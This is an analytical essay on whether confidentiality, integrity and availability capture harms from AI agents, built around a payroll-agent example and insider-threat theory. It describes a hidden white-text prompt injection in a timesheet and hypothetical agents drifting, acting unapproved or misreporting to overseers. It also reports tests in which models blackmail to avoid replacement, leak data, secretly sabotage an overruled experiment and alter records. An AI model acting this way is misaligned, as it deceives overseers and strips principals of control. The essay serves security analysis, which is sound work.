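# What the confidentiality, integrity and availability triad misses about harms from AI agents

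## The triad, AI agents and the four harms in question

Information security is the protection of information and the systems that hold it. The field usually defines it by three properties that information should keep, known as the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when people had begun to share computers and the typical worry was that someone would read or change someone else's files. Companies now also give access to their files to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools. An agent can do harm without an attacker and without exceeding the access it was given. Researchers have not settled whether the triad covers such harm.

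### Three properties of information

The usual definitions of the triad's terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The March 2026 final draft of *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, ISO's overview of a family of security standards, defines information security as the "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information". Confidentiality means keeping information away from any person, organization or program that is not authorized to have it. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". Availability is the "property of being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity".

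A company's payroll database, for example, holds each employee's salary, hours, tax details and bank account number. Confidentiality fails if a sales rep reads what everyone else earns. Integrity fails if a thief swaps one bank account number for another. It also fails if a clerk mistypes 3,200 as 2,300, or leaves the table incomplete by forgetting to enter a new hire. Availability fails if the server is down when the clerk has to send the wages.

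A loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability does not need an attacker. ISO counts human error, fire and flood among the threats to information, alongside espionage and sabotage, so a typing error counts too.

The three definitions in the 2026 draft differ by one word from those in the 2016 edition, which *Defining Information Security* (Lundgren and Möller, 2017) quotes. Lundgren and Möller want to replace the triad, but they call it the dominating definition in the literature. Other scholars have doubted that it is broad enough, and Donn Parker, a writer on computer crime, added further properties to it. *The CIA Strikes Back* (Samonas and Coss, 2014) recounts how practitioners have still kept it as their point of reference.

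The triad began as a list of things that go wrong. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out three categories of security violation, which they credited to earlier specialists:

- unauthorized release, where the wrong person reads information and can take advantage of it
- unauthorized modification, where the wrong person changes it, perhaps without ever seeing it
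- unauthorized denial of use, where an intruder keeps a rightful user from the information, for example by crashing the system or "firing a bullet into a computer"

These categories correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability, though the second matches integrity only loosely. Saltzer and Schroeder's second category depends on whether the person who made the change was authorized, while ISO's integrity depends on whether the record is correct. The clerk's typo is a loss of integrity by ISO's definition but not a violation on the 1975 list, because the clerk was authorized to edit the record.

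All three of ISO's properties belong to information. None of them concerns whether the person or program using the information is pursuing the right aim, or is answerable to anyone. Confidentiality and availability also depend on who is authorized, but the draft does not include "authorized" among its twelve defined terms. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that, in their three categories, an act is unauthorized if it goes against the wishes of whoever is in charge of the information. It need not break the rules that the system is meant to enforce, so an act that the system allows can still be unauthorized. They thought the biggest complication in a shared computer was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user.

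### How an agent works

Software developers disagreed for years about what an agent is. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defined it this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a model on its own answers a query in one pass, while an agent takes many steps. The agent collects information, chooses an action, carries it out, checks the result and changes course if necessary.

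*Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, describes how a control program called the harness runs the model in a loop. At each step, the harness gives the model its current context, which consists of the task and the history of tool calls and their results. The model responds with the next tool call or a decision that the task is complete. A tool is a function that either fetches information, such as an email, or changes something outside the agent, such as a bank balance. The harness has the tool call carried out, adds the result to the context and starts the next step. Personal assistants such as Muse and Gemini Spark are agents in this sense.

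Suppose the company puts an agent in charge of its payroll database, and the payroll manager gives it the goal of paying the October wages by the 30th. The agent's plan is to collect the timesheets, compute the pay, compare it with September's, and send the payments. With its first tool call, it queries the database for the October timesheets and finds that eleven are missing. The plan had no step for missing timesheets, so the agent uses its next tool call to send eleven reminder emails and postpones the calculation.

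Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. On this basis, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from a company that makes such models, distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process, from simpler systems it calls workflows, in which developers fix the path in code. An agent may pause for human feedback at a checkpoint or when it gets stuck, and developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations. But organizations can also deploy agents "with little to no human oversight", according to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency.

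The company is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. (Saltzer and Schroeder use the word for the entity that receives access, so they would call the agent itself the principal.) An overseer is a person or automated system that checks what an agent does and can correct or stop it. Examples are the payroll manager, who reads the agent's monthly summary and can halt a payment run, and a program that holds back any payment above a set sum.

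Permission is what the access-control system lets an agent do, while authorization is what the principal has approved, which may be narrower. The payroll agent has permission to write to every salary field in the database, because any of them might need to change. But the company has authorized it to change a salary only when the personnel department has approved the change. If the agent raises someone's pay on its own judgment, the database still accepts the edit.

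Traditional security designs mostly ignore that distinction. As *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes, they authenticate a user or program, grant it fixed permissions and treat whatever it does within them as authorized. This is tolerable for a payroll script that runs the same routine every month, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. According to the same paper, an agent with legitimate access may still retrieve information it does not need, share data with an unsuitable outside tool or act against the user's intent.

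Administrators can narrow the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a file that people could open only on weekdays between nine and four, and another that could be changed only if two users agreed. A similar rule could require the personnel department's approval before any salary in the payroll database is changed. But someone has to foresee the need for each rule, and much of what a company wants from its payroll never gets written down, let alone turned into a database setting.

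### Four harms without an attacker

**Goal drift** is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal with no attacker causing it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the term a little more widely, for an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions, and also tests agents under adversarial pressure. The paper raises the concern that a system could drift by adopting a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that small deviations at each step of a long plan can also compound into large ones.

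The company might ask its payroll agent to pay everyone correctly, and mention that it would like fewer correction runs, the extra payments that repair last month's mistakes. At first the agent repairs every discrepancy. In March it leaves a two-dollar underpayment uncorrected because fixing it would take a correction run, and by June it is doing the same with fifty dollars. No single month looks like a change of course, but by autumn the agent is in effect minimizing correction runs while staff are underpaid.

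**Unauthorized initiative** is an action that the agent's permissions allow but the principal did not approve. It can be sudden and even well-intentioned. For example, in early December the agent notes that the holidays are coming and pays the month's wages two weeks early. Every amount and account is correct, but the company had planned to use that cash for a supplier's invoice in the meantime and now cannot pay it.

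**Deception of overseers** covers statements, omissions or selective behavior by an agent that give overseers a false picture. The agent may tell the payroll manager that it has matched all payments against the bank statement when it has matched only half. It may list the 391 payments that went through and omit the nine that bounced, which is misleading even though every line of the report is true. Or it may take more care over the twenty records that the manager samples each month than over the rest. All three count as deception here whether or not the agent intends to mislead, because each leads the manager to believe something false about its work.

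**Erosion of principal control** is a loss of the principal's practical ability to understand, correct or stop an agent. Over two years, the payroll agent replaces the company's pay rules with several thousand lines of its own scripts. The scripts work, but the clerks who used to run the payroll by hand have moved to other jobs, and the manager approves changes she can no longer follow. She can still switch the agent off in a minute by closing its account, but then nobody at the company would know how to pay four hundred people on Friday.

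Researchers have already seen agents behave in ways close to some of these. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing agents in healthcare, summarizes eleven case studies by Shapira and colleagues. Some of their agents turned short conversational requests into permanent background processes with no stopping condition. Some reported a task complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. A false completion report misleads an overseer whatever its cause, though the summary attributes the behavior to agents' poor understanding of their own limits, not to scheming.

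### The contrast with prompt injection

An adversary is a party that deliberately tries to defeat a system's protections. It can cause some of the same damage through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes attackers planting such instructions in documents, emails and web pages. The survey treats the result as an old computer security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate privileges ends up using them for someone who lacks them.

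An employee could bait the payroll agent with a timesheet, submitting a PDF with a line of white text on a white background that tells the agent to replace a colleague's bank account number with the employee's own. The agent opens the file because its job includes reading timesheets. Its model processes the company's instructions and the file's contents as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them, so it may follow the hidden instruction. As with unauthorized initiative, the agent had permission to make the edit, but the company never authorized it. The difference is that this edit happens only because an employee is dishonest, while the harms in the four earlier stories don't depend on anyone's dishonesty.

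The triad covers the timesheet attack. The bank record is now wrong, which is a loss of integrity, and a different hidden instruction could have made the agent email the salary table to a stranger, which would be a loss of confidentiality. Cases without an attacker are harder to place, but NIST counts them as security matters too. Apart from attacks and deliberately planted backdoors, its notice includes the risk that the behavior of "uncompromised models" may threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. It gives the example of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal terms of its objective without doing what was intended. On that wording, an agent's misbehavior can cause a loss of any of the three properties, just as human error or a flood can.

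*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) keeps the triad as fundamental and adds other properties beside it, while *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whether the existing vocabulary is enough or the field needs to name new categories of risk. The payroll stories show why the answer is not obvious. The drifting agent leaves wrong wages in the database, so at least some information is inaccurate. The agent that paid December's wages early left every record accurate, private and available, but the company was still worse off. The question for each of the four harms is therefore whether it is itself a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a cause of such a loss, or something else.

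## The view that the triad is enough

Someone who thinks the triad is enough can accept that agents drift, overstep their authority and mislead people. On this view, such behavior is a security concern because it affects information, and the triad already covers the ways information can be harmed. A misbehaving agent would belong on ISO's list of threats, alongside typing errors and floods, as a new cause of familiar losses.

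### Where the damage ends up

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, reviewed 128 papers on the security of agents and sorted the dangers into seven risks. Four are ways that trouble starts: the agent takes in untrusted material, obeys the wrong instructions, lets data flow where it should not, or hallucinates. The other three are the kinds of harm that result: private data leaks, the agent takes unauthorized actions or corrupts data, or it uses up resources until the system stops working. Kim and colleagues match these three to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so every harm in their scheme falls under the triad.

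The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance includes an invented scenario that ends the same way. Several agents share a job, and a small flaw in how they hand over tasks makes them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents start to make up information, which others accept as true. Then one agent picks a faulty or malicious outside tool, whose instructions spread to another agent and open the way to sensitive data. The agencies call the result "cascading failures in availability, integrity and confidentiality", and the first two begin before an attacker could have played any part.

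Focusing on outcomes also suits the people who have to repair the damage. If the payroll table is wrong, the company must restore it and pay staff what they are owed, whether the cause was a thief, a tired clerk or an AI agent that drifted from its task.

Neither source shows how often agents' harms end this way, though. Kim and colleagues drew on security research, where people look for leaks, tampering and outages, and the agencies invented their scenario. Some harms also damage no information, as when the payroll agent paid December's wages early. The view covers such cases only if integrity is defined more broadly.

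### Integrity for authorized users

ISO's definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness" already covers an authorized clerk's typo. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney went further in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They thought that research on data security had served the military, which cares most about secrets, and had neglected businesses, which need their books to be right. Keeping strangers out does not stop a bookkeeper from stealing, because the bookkeeper already has access to the books.

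Clark and Wilson built their model of integrity on two ideas familiar to accountants. A **well-formed transaction** changes data only in ways that keep it consistent, and it happens completely or not at all. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, every amount goes into two accounts, and an entry in only one of them is an error. **Separation of duties** splits a process among several people so that nobody can carry it through alone. When a business buys something, one person requests it, a second places the order, a third receives the goods and a fourth authorizes the payment.

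Both ideas apply to authorized users. Someone who orders goods and also authorizes the payment breaks the rules, even if the goods are real and the price is fair. The model appeals to defenders of the triad because an agent that does harm within its permissions is in the same position as the bookkeeper, whose misconduct Clark and Wilson could classify as a failure of integrity.

Six months after the paper appeared, 38 security specialists met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to test the model. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) published the proceedings as *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The report includes a summary of the model in nine short rules, written by Peter Neumann and the same Donn Parker who added properties to the triad.

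### An agent's payment under the rules

Suppose the payroll agent is about to pay a driver $3,400 for October. Clark and Wilson's model divides the company's data into trusted data, such as the salary table and the ledger, and untrusted data, such as the timesheets that arrive by email. Users may change trusted data only by running approved programs.

The company first has to decide whether the agent is a user or a program. If it is a program, someone must certify that whatever it does will leave the books consistent, and nobody can promise that about software that works out its steps as it goes. Parker and Neumann explained that the model puts its trust in the system because a system "can be preprogrammed and is highly predictable", while people are neither. An agent is more like a person in this respect. So the company registers the agent as a user, and the agent runs small, ordinary programs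 just as a clerk would. The payment then goes like this:

1. The agent gives the driver's timesheet to an intake program, which must either turn it into a valid entry or reject it. The program rejects a timesheet that claims more hours than October contains.
2. The agent asks a wage program to prepare the payment. The system confirms the agent's identity and checks a list to see whether it may run this program on this data. Only a security officer can change the list.
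3. The wage program enters the $3,400 in the ledger twice, once as a wage cost and once as money owed to the driver. If either entry fails, it cancels both.
4. The payment waits for the payroll manager, because whoever prepares a payment may not release it.
5. A log that the agent cannot alter records each operation.
6. At the end of the month, a checking program compares the ledger with the bank statement, to make sure that the trusted data still matches the world outside.

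These rules stop some of the harm that ordinary permissions allow. An agent that decided on its own to raise someone's pay could only propose the raise, and the personnel department would have to confirm it.

The rules could also expose the agent that drifted into underpaying people, but checking its records against the bank statement would not be enough. If the agent records $3,350 and pays $3,350, the two figures agree, but the driver is still fifty dollars short. The workshop's participants recognized that a system can be in balance and still contain an error. They suggested borrowing a practice from auditors, who send slips asking the other party to a transaction to confirm it. A few slips to the drivers would have revealed the missing fifty dollars.

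The early December payment passes every automatic step because none of them checks the date. The payroll manager might stop it when it reaches her, but only if she notices the date and remembers the supplier's invoice.

According to Katzke and Ruthberg's report, participants in the 1987 workshop already had reservations about the model. They found it a useful first approximation, but it was neither complete nor fully consistent, and it only partly met the need for integrity. The group that studied how to prove a system correct was the most doubtful. Many of its experts thought the hardest question was whether a series of well-formed transactions is itself well-formed, and the group wondered whether Clark and Wilson's reasoning held for anything but "toy systems".

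That doubt matters more for agents, because their job is to carry out operations in sequence. The payroll agent could grant forty salary advances in a morning, each one valid and properly recorded, and leave too little in the account for Friday's wages. Requiring the manager to approve each advance doesn't prevent this if she reviews them one at a time.

The workshop's participants judged the strength of separation of duties by how much the people involved differ in their motives and abilities, and they ranked two people typing in the same data as the weakest form. Two agents that run on the same model probably differ even less, since whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and that a human also approve actions with high stakes, where the human adds most of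 the protection by the workshop's standard.

### Making room inside the triad

Clark and Wilson widened one of the three properties, while Samonas and Coss defend widening all three. Scholars had complained since the 2000s that the triad leaves out the people and organizations around the machines, and had proposed additions to it. Samonas and Coss argue that the triad will keep its central role because a broader understanding of its three terms can accommodate those additions. They reject the explanation that practitioners stayed loyal to the triad because they ignored the scholars or thought them wrong.

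A defender of the triad can treat agents the same way. If the payroll agent reports to the manager that it has matched every payment when it has matched half, the report is inaccurate. Inaccurate information is a loss of integrity, so on this view the triad does not need honesty as a fourth property.

Samonas and Coss wrote in 2014 about human organizations, so applying their argument to AI agents is an extrapolation. Their argument is also hard to refute, because the triad can never turn out to be incomplete if a defender may redefine its three terms whenever someone points out a gap. A better test is whether people who have to sort real risks still find the widened terms useful. Several recent documents give some indication of whether they do.

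### What current documents do with agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come closest to endorsing the view. They want organizations to handle AI security within established cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software and face many of the same threats as other IT systems, so proven principles still apply. Some of the agencies' advice resembles Clark and Wilson's. They say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and that developers should divide the work among agents with separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts.

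But the agencies also list goal misalignment and deceptive behavior among the risks. They describe an agent meant to maximize a system's uptime that turns off security updates to avoid reboots. They warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to escape a shutdown, or hide a vulnerability it has found. They class these as behavior risks and do not assign them to confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also admit that governance designed for humans does not always work for agents, and they advise organizations to add system-theoretic methods to their security analysis.

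The guidance therefore supports a weaker claim than that the triad is enough. An established framework contains much more than the triad, including identity management, monitoring and incident response plans. An organisation can make its security department responsible for agents without believing that three properties cover everything an agent might do wrong. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper, for example, gives protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability as the purpose of securing agents, but also calls for thinking "beyond conventional cybersecurity" and includes misalignment among the sources of harmful actions. It illustrates misalignment with a coding agent that cheats to pass its tests instead of doing what the user wanted.

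Kim and colleagues use the triad to sort agents' failures, and they file four of their seven risks under integrity: unsafe data flow, wrong instructions, unintended or unauthorized actions, and hallucinations and other model mistakes. Their definition of integrity only partly fits that list. It requires data and the agent's control flow, roughly the order in which it does things, to remain "trustworthy and unaltered by unauthorized entities". A model that invents a bank account number has altered the data, but it is not an unauthorized entity, so its mistake counts as an integrity failure only because of the word "trustworthy". Kim and colleagues do not explain how broadly they mean that word. They also add a fourth goal, contextual security, to keep an agent's context in line with the user's task.

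NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines integrity more broadly. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker wants to break availability, integrity or privacy, the field's usual term for a category that includes confidentiality. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker's objectives. The first half of that definition fits the drifting payroll agent fairly well. In a slide presentation, Vassilev describes the category more simply as "Cause incorrect model output".

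The second half of the definition excludes the payroll agent because no attacker is involved. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their scope. So NIST's definition of integrity is broad enough for a misbehaving agent, but it appears in a document that covers only attacks. The March 2025 edition of the taxonomy is still current, and NIST's web page for it mentions a correction for a future update but no successor.

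For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a category to the triad called misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on it. A user might trick a chatbot into giving instructions its developer trained it to refuse. The chatbot is then failing to meet its intended objectives, so NIST could have called this an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues made it a separate category, which suggests that even people who define integrity broadly don't want to put everything in it.

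Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) make a similar choice in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents. They count the "integrity of the agent's behavior" among the things worth protecting, meaning that the agent follows its intended policies and goals rather than an attacker's instructions. When an attack makes an agent violate its usage policies, they call it a break of "policy integrity". But they list alignment and accountability as concerns in addition to the triad.

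### The trouble with a broad integrity

The main objection to the broad reading is that if integrity means the system does what it should, the term no longer distinguishes one kind of failure from another. A clerk's typo, a drifting agent, a false report and an early payment would all be integrity failures, although they need different responses. A check on the input may catch the typo, but to catch the drift, someone has to compare the agent's work over many months. The false report needs an independent look at the bank statement, and the early payment needs a clearer agreement about what the agent may decide. If the payroll manager hears only that integrity was lost, she doesn't know which of these to do.

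If integrity is read in the broadest way, to mean that an agent does what it should, then confidentiality and availability become two kinds of integrity and also lose their distinct meanings. An agent that emails the salary table to a stranger isn't doing what it should, and neither is one that crashes on payday, so both are integrity failures.

Defenders of the triad can reply that a broad category is no problem as long as people subdivide it. Vassilev and colleagues divide integrity violations against generative AI into six types. Five are kinds of attack, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, so they are of little use for classifying harms without an attacker. The sixth, misaligned outputs, describes what the system produces instead of how an attacker got in, so it is closer to what the payroll company needs.

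Clark and Wilson's rules offer a better way to subdivide integrity, because each rule covers a different kind of failure. The typo and the drifting agent's underpayment both break the rule that trusted data must match the world. The unapproved raise breaks the separation of duties, and a payment missing from the log breaks the rule on records. With labels like these, the manager would know where to look, and the company could still classify every failure under integrity.

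These rules also limit integrity to the state of the trusted data and how it changes, which keeps integrity from absorbing confidentiality and availability. Emailing the salary table to a stranger doesn't change the table, so it remains a matter of confidentiality. But the same limit excludes the early December payment, which changed the data in a valid way.

The company could make that payment count as an integrity violation by adding the pay date to its trusted data. A payment on the 16th would then contradict the record, and the wage program would not make it. The same remedy works for any expectation the company writes down in a form a program can check. For expectations it never writes down, the defender has to fall back on the broadest reading, in which integrity means whatever the company would have wanted.

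## The view that the agent should be treated as an insider

A company never writes down everything it expects of a bookkeeper, but it can still protect itself from one. Security specialists call such people insiders, because they can do harm with access they legitimately hold. Some researchers want organizations to treat AI agents the same way. On this view, confidentiality, integrity and availability are still worth protecting, and the agent is one more insider who might damage them.

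### Malicious, careless and confused

The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University studies insiders. The university's slide presentation *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorized access to an organization's assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organization. The assets include people, technology and buildings as well as information.

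An insider can do harm maliciously, like a bookkeeper who steals, or through carelessness. INSA, the US Intelligence and National Security Alliance, lists accidentally publishing sensitive information, falling for a phishing scam and losing records as examples of carelessness. Because CERT's definition of an insider threat includes carelessness, nobody has to decide whether the payroll agent meant to underpay the drivers before calling it one.

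CERT's idea of harm is also broader than the triad. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) lists damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability as one kind of insider harm, alongside harm to employees or customers, damage to the organization's reputation and disruption of its mission. The early December payment could therefore count as an insider incident if the missing cash disrupted the company's work.

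A **confused deputy** differs from both kinds of insider because someone else exploits its authority. The name comes from an incident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, which Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, and the billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

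Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to keep them apart. He recommended capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would then write its debugging notes only to a file for which the customer had supplied a token, and the customer had no token for the billing file.

The timesheet with hidden instructions also makes the payroll agent a confused deputy. But when the agent pays December's wages early, it acts only on the company's authority, so keeping two sources of authority apart would not help. When a harm involves no attacker, the agent is more like a malicious or careless insider than a confused deputy.

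### When a breach begins

Insiders also raise a problem for the triad itself. Lundgren and Möller argue that it describes the consequences of a security breach and not the breach. Their main example is Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The real Snowden may have forged digital keys to get some of them, so Lundgren and Möller imagine a Snowden who had authorized access to every document he collected. They then consider three endings:

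- Snowden gives the documents to an outsider.
- Snowden sets off to deliver the documents but has a traffic accident on the way. The plan comes to light, and the documents are back in safe hands before any outsider sees them.
- Snowden delivers the documents, but the police raid the outsider's hiding place, shoot the outsider dead and recover the documents before anyone else can read them.

The traffic accident did not breach confidentiality by ISO's definition, because no unauthorized person saw the documents. Lundgren and Möller find it implausible that security was therefore never breached. The people who recovered the documents would more naturally say that security had been breached and the documents were now safe.

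The police raid example is meant to rebut a possible defence of the triad, that only serious consequences make something a breach. Confidentiality was lost when the outsider received the documents, but the NSA ended up no worse off than after the accident. Lundgren and Möller conclude that in all three cases the breach came earlier, when a trusted employee prepared to misuse his access.

The defender has a better answer, which depends on what "authorized" means. The NSA's systems let the imagined Snowden open the documents, but the NSA had never approved of his collecting them to give away. If "authorized" means approved, he was already an unauthorized reader when he gathered them, so confidentiality failed before he set off.

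That answer does not work for their other example, in which an administrator controls an organization's entire information system and someone takes her children hostage. Until she obeys an order, nobody has read, changed or blocked anything, with or without approval. But the hostage-taker could do anything to the system through her, so Lundgren and Möller consider the system insecure while the children are captive, even if the hostage-taker never uses that power. The defender can still call the kidnapping a threat and not a loss, but the organization would then have to say that its information stayed secure throughout.

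Lundgren and Möller also argue that the triad can make secure things look insecure. A time lock protects what is behind it by making it unavailable, even to people entitled to it. An artwork made of magnetic words that anyone may rearrange has no fixed content to preserve, so changing it harms nobody.

Lundgren and Möller propose the **Appropriate Access** definition instead. Information is secure for a particular stakeholder if, and only if, every agent has just the appropriate access to every part of it, judged by that stakeholder's needs. "Agent" covers both people and technical systems, so the definition applies to software. Under this definition, the imagined Snowden's access stopped being appropriate for the NSA when he turned against it, even though his permissions stayed the same. They would keep the triad as a useful but fallible rule of thumb.

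### An agent with a changed aim

Suppose that by February the payroll agent prioritizes avoiding correction runs over paying people correctly, but no discrepancy has come up yet. Every salary and payment is right, so the company has lost nothing by ISO's definition. But the salary table is already insecure by Lundgren and Möller's definition, because the company would not want an agent with that aim to have write access to it.

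Their definition also covers the early payment in December. An agent that would pay everyone two weeks early on its own judgment should not have had control of the payment date. The company's information was therefore insecure before December, although nobody knew it.

But the definition doesn't help the company detect when an aim has changed. Lundgren and Möller say that a conflict of values is arguably not a breach without a willingness to act on it, and both are hard to observe. By Snowden's account, he told more than ten officials about his objections, so the NSA had some warning. An agent whose aim changes may give no warning, and the first sign could be a wrong wage, which the company would also catch using the triad.

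The definition also depends on who counts as the stakeholder. Lundgren and Möller give the example of a Cold War spy who steals American secrets to sell to the Soviet Union. The secrets are secure for the Americans once they get them back from the spy, and for the Soviets once the Soviets have them.

An AI agent can face the same kind of conflict. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which an agent works on the laptop of a startup founder who is hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed facts from the laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The agent's access was inappropriate from the founder's point of view, but the investors would probably have welcomed it. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse to help in such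 a case but should not act as enforcers of the law.

The natural stakeholder for the payroll agent is its principal, the company, but it may be unclear who speaks for the company. The finance department may want the agent to hold payments until the last day, while the personnel department wants it to correct every underpayment immediately. Someone with authority over both departments has to decide, preferably before the agent makes the choice itself. A payroll that is secure for the company may also fail to protect the drivers, who have a stake in accurate wages.

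Lundgren and Möller admit that their definition can look empty. They reply that it has to be open-ended because organizations have different needs, and that each must work out what "appropriate" means in its own case. This has the same problem as the broadest reading of integrity, since "appropriate" can also mean whatever the company would have wanted. But the definition does point the company to a decision it can make about whether this agent should have this access to this record.

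### Agents that turned on their employers in tests

The best-known evidence for the insider comparison is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers tested 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in simulated workplaces (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). They compared the models' behavior to that of a trusted colleague who suddenly begins to work against the company.

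In the most famous scenario, the model had access to a fictional company's email. The messages it read showed that the company was about to replace it and that the person responsible was having an extramarital affair. The model could accept being replaced or use the affair for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

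The technology news site VentureBeat reported that some models blackmailed the executive even when their replacement would have had the same goals. The site also described a scenario in which a military contractor's new direction conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some of these runs, even when nobody threatened to replace them. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

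These rates don't predict how often an agent would blackmail someone at work. The researchers deliberately limited the agent to a choice between failure and harm, and they acknowledged that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives. They also left out safeguards such as human review of the agent's output. At the time, they knew of no such behavior in real deployments.

Claude blackmailed more often when it concluded that the scenario was real (55.1% of runs) than when it thought it was in a test (6.5%). The artificial setting may therefore have lowered the rate in some runs, even though the lack of alternatives raised it.

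### What later models did

Blackmail has largely disappeared from newer Claude models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the old behavior to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. They believe that in the blackmail scenario the model fell back on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, and continued the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

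There is reason for some caution about the perfect scores. Anthropic had trained two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

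Lynch and colleagues also built new scenarios for newer models from six developers. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory has to run an experiment after the project leader overrules its objections. They ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and openly interfered in another eight. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. All 12 models changed or blocked the experiment without authorization in some runs and told the team, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13.

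Leaks were rare in a scenario about a misleading safety claim. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in three of 20 runs, six other models did so once each, and six never did. Models more readily helped a dishonest person. In all 20 runs of the startup scenario, DeepSeek V4 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against the founder, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

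These numbers are not a basis for ranking the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to some models more than others. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 laboratory runs, its output also included a remark that it might be in a test. But the results show that solving the blackmail problem did not stop models from overriding the people they worked for.

### How far the comparison holds

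Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the most forceful case for the insider view in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They call the risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. They argue that an insider risk requires only authorized access and an action that does damage, intentionally or not. One of their examples of a human insider is Terry Childs, a network engineer who had legitimate control of San Francisco's network and denied the city control of parts of it. An AI agent with the same access could also deny the city control.

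Most existing rules on insiders apply to "a person", so Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to extend them to AI models. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and specifying which behavior would lead to its access being revoked. The comparison between agents and insiders is strongest for these measures, because they all depend on what the agent can reach and what it does. Measures that depend on human psychology are harder to apply to agents.

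Companies expect most disloyalty among employees to come from self-interest, which they try to steer with pay and promotion. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that an AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money, and that it often fails through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A developer could give a payroll agent a financial interest of its own, but that would create the conflict of interest that the company wants to avoid.

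*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) draws a comparison with UK guidance on human insiders and similarly cautions that some of the dangers of a scheming AI may never arise if an agent has no motivation. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail also leaves the motive in doubt. A model that continues a familiar story can do as much damage as an employee with a grievance, but it has no grievance for a manager to find.

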